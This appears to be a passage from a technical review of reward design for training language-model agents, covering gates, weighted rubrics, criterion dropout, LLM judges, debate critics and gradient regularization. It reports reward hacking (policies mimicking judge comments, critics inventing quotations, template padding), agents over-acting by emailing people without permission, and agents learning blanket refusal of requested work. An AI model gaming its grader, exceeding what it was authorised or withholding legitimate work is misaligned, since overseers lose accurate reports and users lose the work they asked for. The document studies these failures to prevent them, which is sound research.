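| Yoon and colleagues | Malformed or repeated tool calls, or no valid answer | Rules | 27.2% of attempts correct | 25.6% with none |

The hard gate performed better each time, but none of these gates checks whether the agent did more than the user authorised. The first checks correctness, and the last mostly checks for wasted effort. The gate on exploited wording is the closest to a restraint criterion.

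The proof result is weaker evidence than the three accuracies suggest, because the test set had only 46 problems and the accuracies amount to 21, 19 and 18 problems solved. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 105 competition problems, giving it solutions to the easier parts of each problem as hints. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each proof was correct and rated its reasoning from 1 to 5. Under the hard gate, a wrong proof earned nothing, and a correct one earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning.

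Tuning may explain the difference between the gates. Tu and colleagues tried nine combinations of reward settings with the hard gate, and the best scored 45.65%. The other eight averaged 41.6%, about the same as the soft gate.

The reported hacking rate, the share of wrong proofs whose reasoning still scored at least 3, was 34.2% without a gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 0% with the hard gate. The 0% may follow from the definition, if the rate was calculated after the hard gate had removed the scores of wrong proofs. The 34.2% is more informative because it means the judge rated the reasoning as reasonable in about a third of the wrong proofs.

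Those proofs matter because each group contained only two attempts. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, two different rewards always produce the same pair of equal and opposite advantages, however close the rewards are. As long as correct proofs outscore wrong ones in every version, a larger penalty for wrong proofs doesn't change the advantages. The hard gate can help only when both proofs are wrong. It gives both a reward of zero, so training doesn't reinforce whichever sounds better.

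### A veto on tricks

Li and colleagues change the rubric during training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the policy's answer meets a criterion only through a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one to forbid the trick. In one case the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the policy returned a Python script because the rubric asked only for "a script". The judge added a criterion requiring a broadcast script. The reward is then:

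reward = share of all criteria met × (1 if the answer meets every anti-trick criterion, otherwise 0)

Averaging is weaker because an answer can offset a violation by meeting other criteria. Suppose a rubric has nine ordinary criteria and one that forbids a trick. An answer that uses the trick and meets the other nine scores 0.9, while an answer that avoids the trick but misses two ordinary criteria scores only 0.8. Under the veto, the first answer scores 0. In the ablation on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the veto also raised the Arena-Hard score from 3.4 to 5.3.

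Another of their ablations made the gate's check less reliable by withholding the reference answer, so the judge had to recognise tricks unaided. Frontier models that audited the judge's decisions agreed with 65.3% of them, compared with 95.2% when it had the reference. The policy trained with this gate scored 77.4 on InfoBench, a test of instruction-following, compared with 81.2 for ordinary rubric training with no anti-trick criteria. It was also slightly worse on a second instruction-following test, though better on Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies any criterion that is wrong.

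### Ending bad rollouts early

Yoon and colleagues stop a rollout and give it zero when, for example, it calls a tool that doesn't exist or keeps repeating a query. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it eight times on each of 120 questions. The gain of 1.6 percentage points is only about 15 more correct answers in 960 attempts. Verma estimates how many training runs it takes to establish a difference reliably:

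runs per version ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation between runs ÷ difference)²

Verma measured a standard deviation of 5 points across runs. With that much variation, confirming a gain of 1.6 points would take about 150 runs of each version. Yoon and colleagues' setup may vary less, but the accuracy gain is weak evidence for the gate.

The change in behaviour is much larger. With the gate, the average number of tool calls per question fell from 76 to 55, the frequency of repeated calls from 49% to 11%, and the share of questions without a valid answer from 10.7% to zero. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the zero reward from that of stopping the rollout.

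An LLM judge decides whether the surviving rollouts answered correctly. Yoon and colleagues run the judge five times and use the majority verdict, which raised accuracy from 25.2% with a single verdict to 27.2%. A single verdict differed from the majority in 8.2% of cases. Taking the majority removes some of the randomness in the verdicts, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

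Majority voting could weaken a restraint gate. If a judge catches a violation 30% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of five votes will catch it only 16% of the time. Requiring only one vote raises detection to 83%, but it also raises a 10% false alarm rate to 41%.

### What if every rollout violates?

When a violation cancels the reward and every rollout in a group is flagged, all the rewards are zero and the grader's scores have no effect on the GRPO update. If a check flags each rollout with 90% probability, independently of the others, this happens in 43% of groups of eight.

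*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 97 industrial data-analysis tasks in which an early result may rule out later steps. In one task, inspectors judge circuit boards by eye, and the agent should stop when two studies show that their judgments are unreliable. All 13 models tested computed the results correctly and then analysed the inspectors' data anyway. A hard gate on that mistake would have given all of them zero.

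The benchmark's own formula is milder about this mistake:

score = combined quality of the analysis × (1 − misuse) × integrity

The quality term is a harmonic mean of four measures, including whether the agent stopped where it should. Misuse is a soft gate between 0 and 1 that reduces the score when the agent violates statistical assumptions. Integrity is a hard gate that becomes 0, which cancels the score, if the agent opens data that the environment has withheld. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.571 on the circuit-board task despite running extra analyses. When the instructions said that stopping was acceptable, it stopped and scored 1.0.

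Peng and colleagues recalculated their ranking with 11 other versions of the formula, some of which dropped one of the gates. The top three models stayed the same, and no model moved more than two places. But this is weak evidence about whether gates matter in training. No model opened withheld data in any reported run, so the integrity gate apparently never closed, and removing it couldn't have changed the ranking. The misuse term was also usually zero.

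A soft gate avoids the tie, but it may not teach the policy to avoid the violation. Suppose all four rollouts of the group above had emailed the attendees, with the same rewards of 0.7, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4 for their work. A soft gate of 0.5 halves every reward and the standard deviation, so the advantages are exactly those in the "No penalty" column. An additive penalty also cancels out. In both cases, the update reinforces the violating rollout that scored highest for its work.

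That is useful if the agent must first learn to do the task. To teach restraint, every scheme needs groups that contain both clean and violating rollouts. A policy that violates in 97.9% of its attempts, as one of Shen's did, would produce no clean rollout in 84% of groups of eight. This may be one reason adding a penalty late only partly removed the habit.

Verma suggests getting more mixed groups by first fine-tuning on good examples or by starting with easier tasks. Yoon and colleagues filtered their tasks instead, discarding ambiguous ones and those their model always or never solved, which cut 21,000 candidates to about 700. On the smaller set, 71% of groups had enough difference in reward to learn from, compared with 38% on the full set. The model trained on the smaller set also scored higher, 27.2% against 21.0%. To train restraint, a developer could similarly keep tasks on which the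 untrained policy commits a violation in some attempts but not others.

A temporary instruction might also produce clean rollouts. In the *DMAIC-Bench* experiments, telling GPT-6 Astra that it could stop raised its accuracy from 23% to 79% on decisions where it should stop or change course, but lowered it from 82% to 67% on decisions where it should continue. Clean rollouts obtained this way would therefore need checking for unfinished work.

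### Does a gate have to be smooth?

Verma's gate opens gradually, multiplying the extra terms by F1 × sigmoid(F1). F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The multiplier is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect match. Verma argues that jumping from 0 to 1 makes training unstable, and that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable.

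Differentiability can't be the reason, because policy-gradient methods such as GRPO never differentiate the reward. In its basic form, the gradient they estimate is:

gradient = average over rollouts of (reward × gradient of the rollout's log-probability)

The derivative applies to the policy's probabilities, which change smoothly with its parameters. The reward, or the advantage in GRPO, is a number that multiplies the result. It doesn't need to be differentiable, which is why training on pass-or-fail tests can work.

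A graded gate can still help by distinguishing answers that would otherwise tie. If two answers have an F1 of 0.4, but one is based on retrieved text and the other is guessed, a gate that opens only for perfect answers would give both a reward of 0.4. Verma's multiplier is about 0.24 at that score, so a bonus of 0.2 for using the retrieved text adds about 0.05. GRPO can turn even that small difference into a sizeable advantage. A hard gate's jump can also make rewards noisier when many rollouts fall close to the threshold, so Verma's worry about stability is reasonable.

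But Verma's ablations tested four changes to the reward or training method, and none compared a smooth gate with a hard one. A later table in the same book lists "full gating (hard)" as the reason for the search agent's success. The evidence for gating is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of gate.

A graded gate for restraint also needs a measure of severity, which could be the number of people the agent emailed without permission. A judge's confidence that a violation occurred would be a riskier measure, because the agent could raise its reward by making the violation less obvious.

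### Which term should depend on which?

Verma's search-agent formula applies its penalties, like its bonus, only when the answer passes the gate. A completely wrong answer therefore gets no extra penalty for wasteful searching. That may be acceptable for a search agent, since the wrong answer already gets no reward. The same arrangement would be a mistake for over-actions, because an agent that failed to find a new meeting time could email every client in the database without being penalized further.

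Verma's later advice for web agents avoids this by applying safety penalties whether or not the task succeeds, while efficiency bonuses still require success or verified progress. A hard gate that gives the task reward only if the agent shows restraint doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent that fails the task already gets zero. Only a penalty that can take the reward below zero gives a failed rollout with an over-action a lower reward than a failed rollout without one.

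A hard gate has the same weakness after the first violation. One uninvited email and fifty both receive zero reward, so training doesn't favour the smaller mistake. Barnes's capped penalty for containing the wrong computers had a similar problem. Subtracting a separate penalty for each violation, without a cap, would penalise fifty emails more than one. Ending the rollout at the first violation, much as Yoon and colleagues do for bad tool calls, prevents the other 49, but the agent then never practises telling the user about the mistake or undoing it.

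## Can reweighting the criteria protect restraint?

When restraint is one criterion in a weighted rubric, an agent that violates it loses a fixed number of points, which it can earn back on other criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that most of the other criteria reward something being present. An agent that does more therefore usually satisfies more of them.

Suppose the rubric for the earlier request for a new meeting time gives 3 points for a time when everyone is free. A response that sends the uninvited email earns those 3 points and can lose points only on the restraint criterion.

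*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured incentives like this without any training, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward from an ordinary weighted rubric changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test, roughly the medical version of an over-action, added 0.3 because no criterion forbade it. Even a harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about 1 point. A developer could test an agent's reward the same way, by inserting an unrequested email into clean rollouts and checking whether the reward rises.

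### How heavy does the criterion have to be?

Let G be the total weight of the completeness criteria that an over-action wins, and W the weight of the restraint criterion. The criterion works like an additive penalty: a share d of over-acting rollouts lose the W points, and so do a share q of clean ones. Over-acting therefore costs (d − q) × W on average, and it pays when:

G > (d − q) × W

With G = 3, d = 0.8 and q = 0.1, W must exceed 3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3. The restraint criterion in the original meeting rubric had a weight of 3, which would be too low even though the judge catches four emails out of five.

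Training can also lower d, the rate at which the judge flags over-acting rollouts. If the policy finds over-actions that the judge often misses and d drops to 0.3, the weight W must exceed 15. If d falls to q, the judge flags clean and over-acting rollouts equally often, and no weight is enough. If d falls below q, raising W strengthens the incentive to over-act.

The error rates from Im's customer-service study show what this means for real graders. The weights are rough because his sample was small.

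| Grader | d | q | Weight needed when G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 9% | 2% | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 7% | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 20% | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy document | 100% | 73% | 11 |
| Native scoring (code) | 100% | 16% | 3.6 |

A weight of 41 would be hard to live with, since every false alarm would cost a clean rollout 41 points.

G can also be larger than the rubric's author intended, because judges give completeness points for work that isn't there. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. After the deletion, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%.

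### When doing nothing pays best

The obvious response is to choose a very large W, but like a large penalty, that can teach the agent to withhold requested work. If a requested email is worth A points and the check wrongly flags a share *e* of such emails, withholding pays once W exceeds A ÷ e. The weight has to fall between two limits:

G ÷ (d − q) < W < A ÷ e

With A = 3 and e = 0.1, any weight W from 4.3 to 30 works. If d falls to 0.3 and e rises to 0.25, W would have to be both above 15 and below 12, so no weight works.

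A large W also discourages an agent from sending the email when it can't tell whether the user wants it. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the email. If A and G are both 3, d − q is 0.7 and the check never flags requested emails, sending is worth 3 − 0.7 × W × (1 − *p*) on average. That is positive when *p* exceeds 1 − 4.3 ÷ W. When W is 5, the agent gains by sending the email if it is more than about 14% sure the user wants it. That threshold rises to about 71% when W is 15 and 86% when W is 30. In the signal-detection terms that AgentAbstain uses, W changes the agent's general willingness to act (c) but not its ability to tell good cases from bad (d′).

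Training tasks improve d′ only if they reward telling the cases apart. Paired tasks do this by having the user ask only for a new time in one task, and also ask the agent to email everyone about it in the other. The table gives each policy's points over the pair, relative to never emailing, with d = 0.8, q = 0.1, e = 0.1 and A = G = 3.

| Policy | W = 5 | W = 15 | W = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never emails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
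| Always emails | 2.0 | −6.0 | −26.0 |
| Emails only when asked | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

At the first two weights, the agent does best by emailing only when asked. At a weight of 40, false alarms on the requested email make doing nothing the best policy, despite the pairing. Without the second task, training could produce the blanket avoidance that Yu's airline agent showed.

Fan and Yoon use pairs of this kind for medical questions. They copy each prompt, change one fact that matters, such as the patient's age, and score each answer against the rubric for its own version. They also put the answers to both versions in one GRPO group. This adds noise, because answers to the easier version tend to get positive advantages regardless of their quality. All their ablations kept the pairing, so its effect is unknown.

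### Giving penalties their own term

Mehta and colleagues separate a rubric into required, bonus-only and penalty-only criteria:

reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

The developer can then set the penalty for over-acting through β without changing the other weights. If an over-action wins 3 of 10 required criteria, it gains 0.3, so with d − q = 0.7 and a single penalty criterion, β must exceed 0.43 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. But because the last term is an average, listing more over-actions without raising β reduces the penalty for each one. With five penalty criteria, one violation has a weight of only a fifth of β, so β must exceed 2.1.

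Their instruction-following experiment didn't test this, because it set α and β to zero and treated every criterion as required. The share of criteria that Qwen3-4B met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, which measures general quality. In a separate experiment, they trained the agent model GLM 4.6 in a simulated company, and its score on tau2-bench's retail tasks rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. Those tasks fail an agent that makes a forbidden change to the database, but the score doesn't measure restraint separately. They report no repeated runs for either result to show how much it varies.

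Their advice on wording may help restraint more than the formula. One criterion for a poem was to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The rubric's author fixed this by defining poetic alliteration. Removing false alarms lowers the weight that a restraint criterion needs. With G = 3 and d = 0.8, cutting the false-alarm rate q from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers that weight from 6 to 4.3.

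### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights can't respond if the policy starts breaking a criterion more often, so several methods adjust them as training proceeds. Fan and Yoon start with weights of 4 for criteria that are nice to have, 5 for should-haves, 6 for must-haves and 8 for contraindications, which are the closest to restraint criteria. After each stage, GPT-5.4-mini grades up to 96 answers, and the weights change as follows:

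weight = starting weight × e^τ

change in τ = 0.1 × (failure rate of this group of criteria − average failure rate)

A cap keeps each weight within a factor of 6/5 of its starting value, so the weight on a contraindication can't exceed 9.6. An over-action that satisfies two should-have criteria at their starting weights gains 10, so it would still raise the total reward even if the check for contraindications were perfect.

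The larger problem is that the weight depends on a grader's estimate of the failure rate. Suppose half of the answers break a contraindication and the average failure rate is 30%. A grader that catches 80% of violations (d = 0.8) and wrongly flags 10% of compliant answers (q = 0.1) reports a failure rate of 45%, so the weight rises. If it catches only 30% of violations (d = 0.3), it reports 20%, and the weight falls even though the true rate of 50% calls for a higher one.

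The full method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. It also rewrites the criteria, checks for evidence and adds a question-answering reward. Freezing both the weights and the wording of the criteria lowered scores by 3.2 points on a health benchmark and 4.4 on a dental one. These results come from single runs and measure the quality of medical answers.

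Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, move weight towards whatever the current rollouts do badly. They estimate how fully a group already satisfies each criterion, P, on a scale from 0 to 1, then multiply the criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)² and rescale so the total stays the same. This helped with general quality. Across three models and six benchmarks of chat, writing, emotional intelligence, science and health, their method beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.38 to 2.50 points. (A hard veto did worse on average than ordinary fixed weights for all three models, which complicates the case for gates.)

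The same formula could be very bad for restraint. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight emails the attendees, and it is the only one that finds a time everyone can make. With fixed weights of 5 for restraint and 3 for the time, sending the email loses 2 points overall. But seven of the eight rollouts satisfy the restraint criterion, so its weight drops to 5 × (1/8)², or about 0.08. Only one satisfies the other criterion, so its weight is 3 × (7/8)², or about 2.3. The rollout that sent the email now scores far higher than the other seven. Huang and colleagues give high-reward rollouts more influence over P, which makes the imbalance worse in this example, and none of their benchmarks would reveal the problem.

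*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) changes the criteria themselves. When a penalty is too hard to avoid, a model rewrites it to cover only clearer or more consequential cases of the same behaviour. That may be sensible for a writing fault, but for restraint, it could leave an agent that keeps sending uninvited emails with a rubric that tolerates most of them.

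### Weighting by the type of task

Of the reweighting methods here, only the one in *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) was tested on whether agents act safely. It scores each rollout on four dimensions, with fixed weights for each type of task.

| Task type | Training tasks | Tool use | Tool arguments | Final response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,000 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
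| Sensitive but legitimate | 235 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Benign | 118 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Restraint counts most when acting is wrong and helpfulness counts most when acting is right, so the weighting has some of the effect of paired tasks. Code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a separate model judges.

The reward needed two additions. A rollout that runs out of tokens gets a fixed −0.5. A rollout whose final response has an empty reasoning section loses 0.6 on a rubric scale from −1 to 1. Without this penalty, the policy could skip its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria. The penalty applies only when the section is completely empty, so the policy could avoid it by writing one pointless sentence. Neither ablation study tested how much this penalty helped.

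Loye and colleagues trained three models with GRPO and compared the results with several alternatives, including a simpler reward based on refusals and permitted tools. Average risk combines four safety benchmarks.

| Model and training | Average risk | Function-calling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, simpler rule-based reward | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, RUBAS | 15.9% | 79.5% |
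| GLM-4.7-Flash, untrained | 37.1% | 68.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, simpler rule-based reward | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, preference training | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, RUBAS | 28.2% | 71.0% |

The two GLM models with the lowest risk had broken down into repetitive text or stopped calling tools. Ranking by safety score alone would have put them first.

The exact weights made little difference. When GPT-5.1 chose weights for each task instead, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points lower, and function-calling accuracy changed by at most one point. Removing a whole dimension mattered more. Without the final-response dimension, Qwen3-8B's safety score fell from about 84% to 72%.

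The safety benchmarks mostly cover malicious requests, planted instructions and unsafe tool use, which overlap only partly with over-action. The closest evidence on over-action is a single case in which a user asked an agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the comparison models deleted files, while the RUBAS model asked for confirmation first. Function-calling accuracy also doesn't show whether the trained agent now refuses legitimate requests that look risky.

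### Charging for anything unnecessary

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compared their method with the most direct form of reweighting, which simply raises the weights of criteria about what an answer should leave out. Their own reward, FORK, produced answers with less unnecessary or incorrect content than any of the methods they compared it with, and still covered about as much of the rubric as the standard reward did. It combines coverage with *precision*, the share of the answer's sentences that are both correct and needed for the rubric. When the two count equally, the formula is:

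reward = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 10.6% of medical questions when the model was trained with the standard reward, and on 68.0% when it was trained with FORK.

Precision can reward restraint without anyone having to list the over-actions in advance. For an agent, it could be the share of actions that the request needed. But this measure treats a harmful action like a superfluous one. An agent that takes 19 necessary actions, sends one uninvited email and covers the whole rubric gets an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.974. That is higher than the 0.947 for an agent that takes only necessary actions but misses a tenth of the rubric. Serious violations therefore still need a separate penalty.

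*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that training still made medical answers less appropriate when the weights were changed, but that grouping the criteria helped. Training on the ordinary weighted sum raised rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then divided each rubric into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all its criteria and avoided a stated failure. With this change, coverage reached 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8, still well below the 54.1 measured before training.

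Grouping increases the penalty for a violation. If a restraint criterion with a weight of 3 shares a group with criteria worth 5 and 2, an agent that breaks it loses all 10 points. As with a hard gate, though, an agent that has already failed another criterion in the group loses no more points by breaking this one.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the criteria's weights fixed but ignore a random selection of criteria at each training step. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini set the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from separate benchmarks.

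Without dropout, the largest model's reference score in medicine peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. In science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

The researchers suspected that the policy was exploiting fixed criteria such as "well-organized", which a tidy template can satisfy on any question. With dropout, a template earns those points only at steps where those criteria are kept. The judge scores all rollouts in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

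They also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts in a group differ most. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the largest medical model. The last column is the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted.

| Training | Reference score | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| 20% dropped | 28.7% | 39.5% |
| 30% dropped | 29.2% | 38.9% |
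| 40% dropped | 28.5% | 38.5% |
| 50% dropped | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| 60% dropped | 27.7% | 37.8% |
| POW3R | 27.0% | 42.2% |

In science, the reference score was 50.4% with all criteria, 56.8% with 30% of them dropped, and 57.4% with 50% dropped. Dropping criteria mainly slowed the later decline in scores and hardly changed the peak scores in either subject.

The medical differences are less convincing than the science gains because they are small compared with the noise. Almost every setting had one run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout, and it scored 26.2% and 23.1%. That 3-point difference is larger than the medical gain in the table and much larger than POW3R's deficit of 1.2 points.

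POW3R may not be harmful in general, either. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that POW3R scored about 0.9 points above ordinary GRPO. Yang and colleagues used a version that doesn't smooth the weights over time and tested it late in training on unfamiliar benchmarks, so the two results may not conflict.

The Block Dropout variant removes similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. Yang and colleagues report that it beat ordinary dropout for every model size and subject, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from comparing it with the weaker of those two medical runs, and it scored slightly below the stronger one.

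### Is dropout safe for a criterion that must always count?

Before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, dropping half of the criteria halves, on average, both what an over-action gains and what it risks, so the required weight doesn't change. This doesn't hold after the division, and Yang and colleagues note the same limit on their own calculation.

Suppose half of a group sends the uninvited email, which wins three completeness criteria worth 1 point each and always loses a restraint criterion worth 10. The rollouts are otherwise identical. With the full rubric, every clean rollout has an advantage of +1. With 50% dropout, the restraint criterion is missing half of the time, and the email then wins unless all three completeness criteria are missing too. GRPO turns even a 1-point lead into an advantage of +1. A clean rollout's average advantage is therefore:

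0.5 − 0.5 × 7/8 ≈ 0.06

Training now barely favours restraint. At 60% dropout the average is −0.07, so training favours the email. Raising the restraint criterion's weight from 10 to 100 wouldn't help, because the division removes the difference. Real rollouts also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect, but dropping a critical criterion is probably still a bad idea.

Block Dropout can be worse. In one of the paper's example rubrics, for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury, only two of the 16 criteria discourage extra material. Their wording is similar enough that they share a block, so whenever that block drops out, nothing in the reward discourages padding.

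Yang and colleagues mention a remedy they didn't test, which is to set the dropout rate to zero for criteria that must always count. If we again ignore the division, exempting restraint while dropping half of the other criteria would lower the required weight from 4.3 to about 2.1. It would also halve the average reward for sending a requested email, so the weight at which inaction earns more reward than sending it would fall from 30 to 15. Exemption also makes the criterion a fixed target again, so it is much safer when code checks the criterion than when an LLM judge does.

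## Can a better judge make the verdicts safe to train on?

An LLM judge is sometimes more accurate than a deterministic rule. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Codex judge about 1,000 recorded runs of agents operating software through its graphical interface, and compared its verdicts with those of the benchmark's own rules. The two disagreed on 71 runs, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from which grader sided with Codex on 48. Rules fail on such tasks when a request has valid outcomes that the rule doesn't list, or when an app update changes what the rule reads. If developers could train safely on a judge's verdicts, they would have a grader for these tasks and for those that no rule covers.

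### Judges that look for evidence

Showing a judge more of a run can make it more lenient. Wan and colleagues took 123 runs in which a single screenshot settled the outcome, and always showed the judge that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same run, the share of the judge's acceptances that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not cause a similar drop.

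SeekJudge therefore splits the reading among four components, all running on the same 9-billion-parameter model. The first describes in a few lines what changed at each step, and the second identifies what each click hit. Together they produce a text timeline. The third reads the timeline and, if something is unclear, picks one screenshot and sends the fourth a question about it, for up to eight rounds. A judge of the meeting agent could work the same way, reading the list of tool calls and then opening the sent-mail folder to see who received what.

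Wan and colleagues used SeekJudge's scores as the reward in GRPO, on tasks in a web browser, presentation software and an operating system. Averaged over two starting models, the policies trained on SeekJudge's scores succeeded on 29.8% of test tasks, compared with 26.5% for policies trained on the rules. The rules also graded the test, which should have favoured the policies trained on them. SeekJudge gives partial credit and the rules don't, but this doesn't fully explain the gain, because a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge still beat the rules, 35.9% to 30.4%, in the one setting where the researchers tried it.

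They also recorded how often the rules passed the same training rollouts as the judge. The table shows the changes in percentage points over 75 training steps for one of the two models. CUAJudge reads many screenshots at once, and OS-Themis is another judge made up of several agents.

| Grader that set the reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the rules' pass rate | Its lead over the rules at the start | At the end |
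|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |
| The rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |

CUAJudge was stricter than the rules at the start of training and far more lenient by the end, although the judge itself had not changed. By CUAJudge's own verdicts, the policies trained with it improved twice as much as those trained with SeekJudge, but by the rules they improved about half as much.

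SeekJudge's unconfirmed 4.2 points could come from reward hacking or from errors in the rules. The runs were also short, and in other experiments hacking took hundreds of steps to appear. Wan and colleagues also calibrated SeekJudge's scores on about 1,000 rollouts that the rules had labelled, which a developer without rules couldn't do. In the one setting where they calibrated it on other benchmarks instead, it still beat the rules, 36.5% to 30.4%. These results are good evidence that a judge can be a useful reward for finishing tasks, but none of the tests measured restraint separately.

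### Paying a critic to object

A judge may miss a flaw that a more capable model could point out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a model write a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, then prompted the same model to criticise it. The judge read both and gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The writer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so if six of the eight accepted the solution, the writer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improved the model in both roles. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title that only the writer's first answer matters after training, and that the critic is there to make the reward more accurate.

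The Google DeepMind researchers deliberately chose a judge weaker than the policy. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, soon overtook it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where they trained the policy on them directly.

| What set the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
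|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the correct answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

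Kenton and colleagues consider that stability more useful than the extra 2 points, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The 2 points are uncertain because they come from only three runs without a critic and four with one, and the statistics treat several attempts at one problem as independent. Some of the stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the writer.

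The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew longer, it won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even within the limits, the critic used capital letters and complained about harmless ambiguities. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words, the critic invented quotations. Letting the writer reply to the critic helped this weakened judge but not the normal one.

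Simpler changes to the judging failed. Reward hacking began sooner when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it graded each separately. Landesberg had found that direct comparison helps a judge choose among fixed responses, so this is another case where a method that helps with selection worked less well as a reward.

A critic is useful only if it can point out something the judge would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) tested five pairings of models on code and logic problems, without training them. Criticism helped in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge checked less when it had a critique to read. A developer can test for both conditions before training.

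When the judge scores restraint, the critic could create a new problem by making a requested email in a clean rollout look unauthorised, because it earns more whenever the judge fails a rollout. That would raise the false alarm rate and could teach the policy to withhold requested work. Code could block the crudest attempts by rejecting any critique that cites a tool call missing from the log. We can't tell from the mathematics experiments how serious the rest of the problem would be, because authorisation is much less clear-cut than the answer to a sum.

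### Steering training away from fragile tricks

Gradient regularization changes the training method and leaves the judge alone. The gradient is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises the reward fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a charge for steepness:

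objective = expected reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

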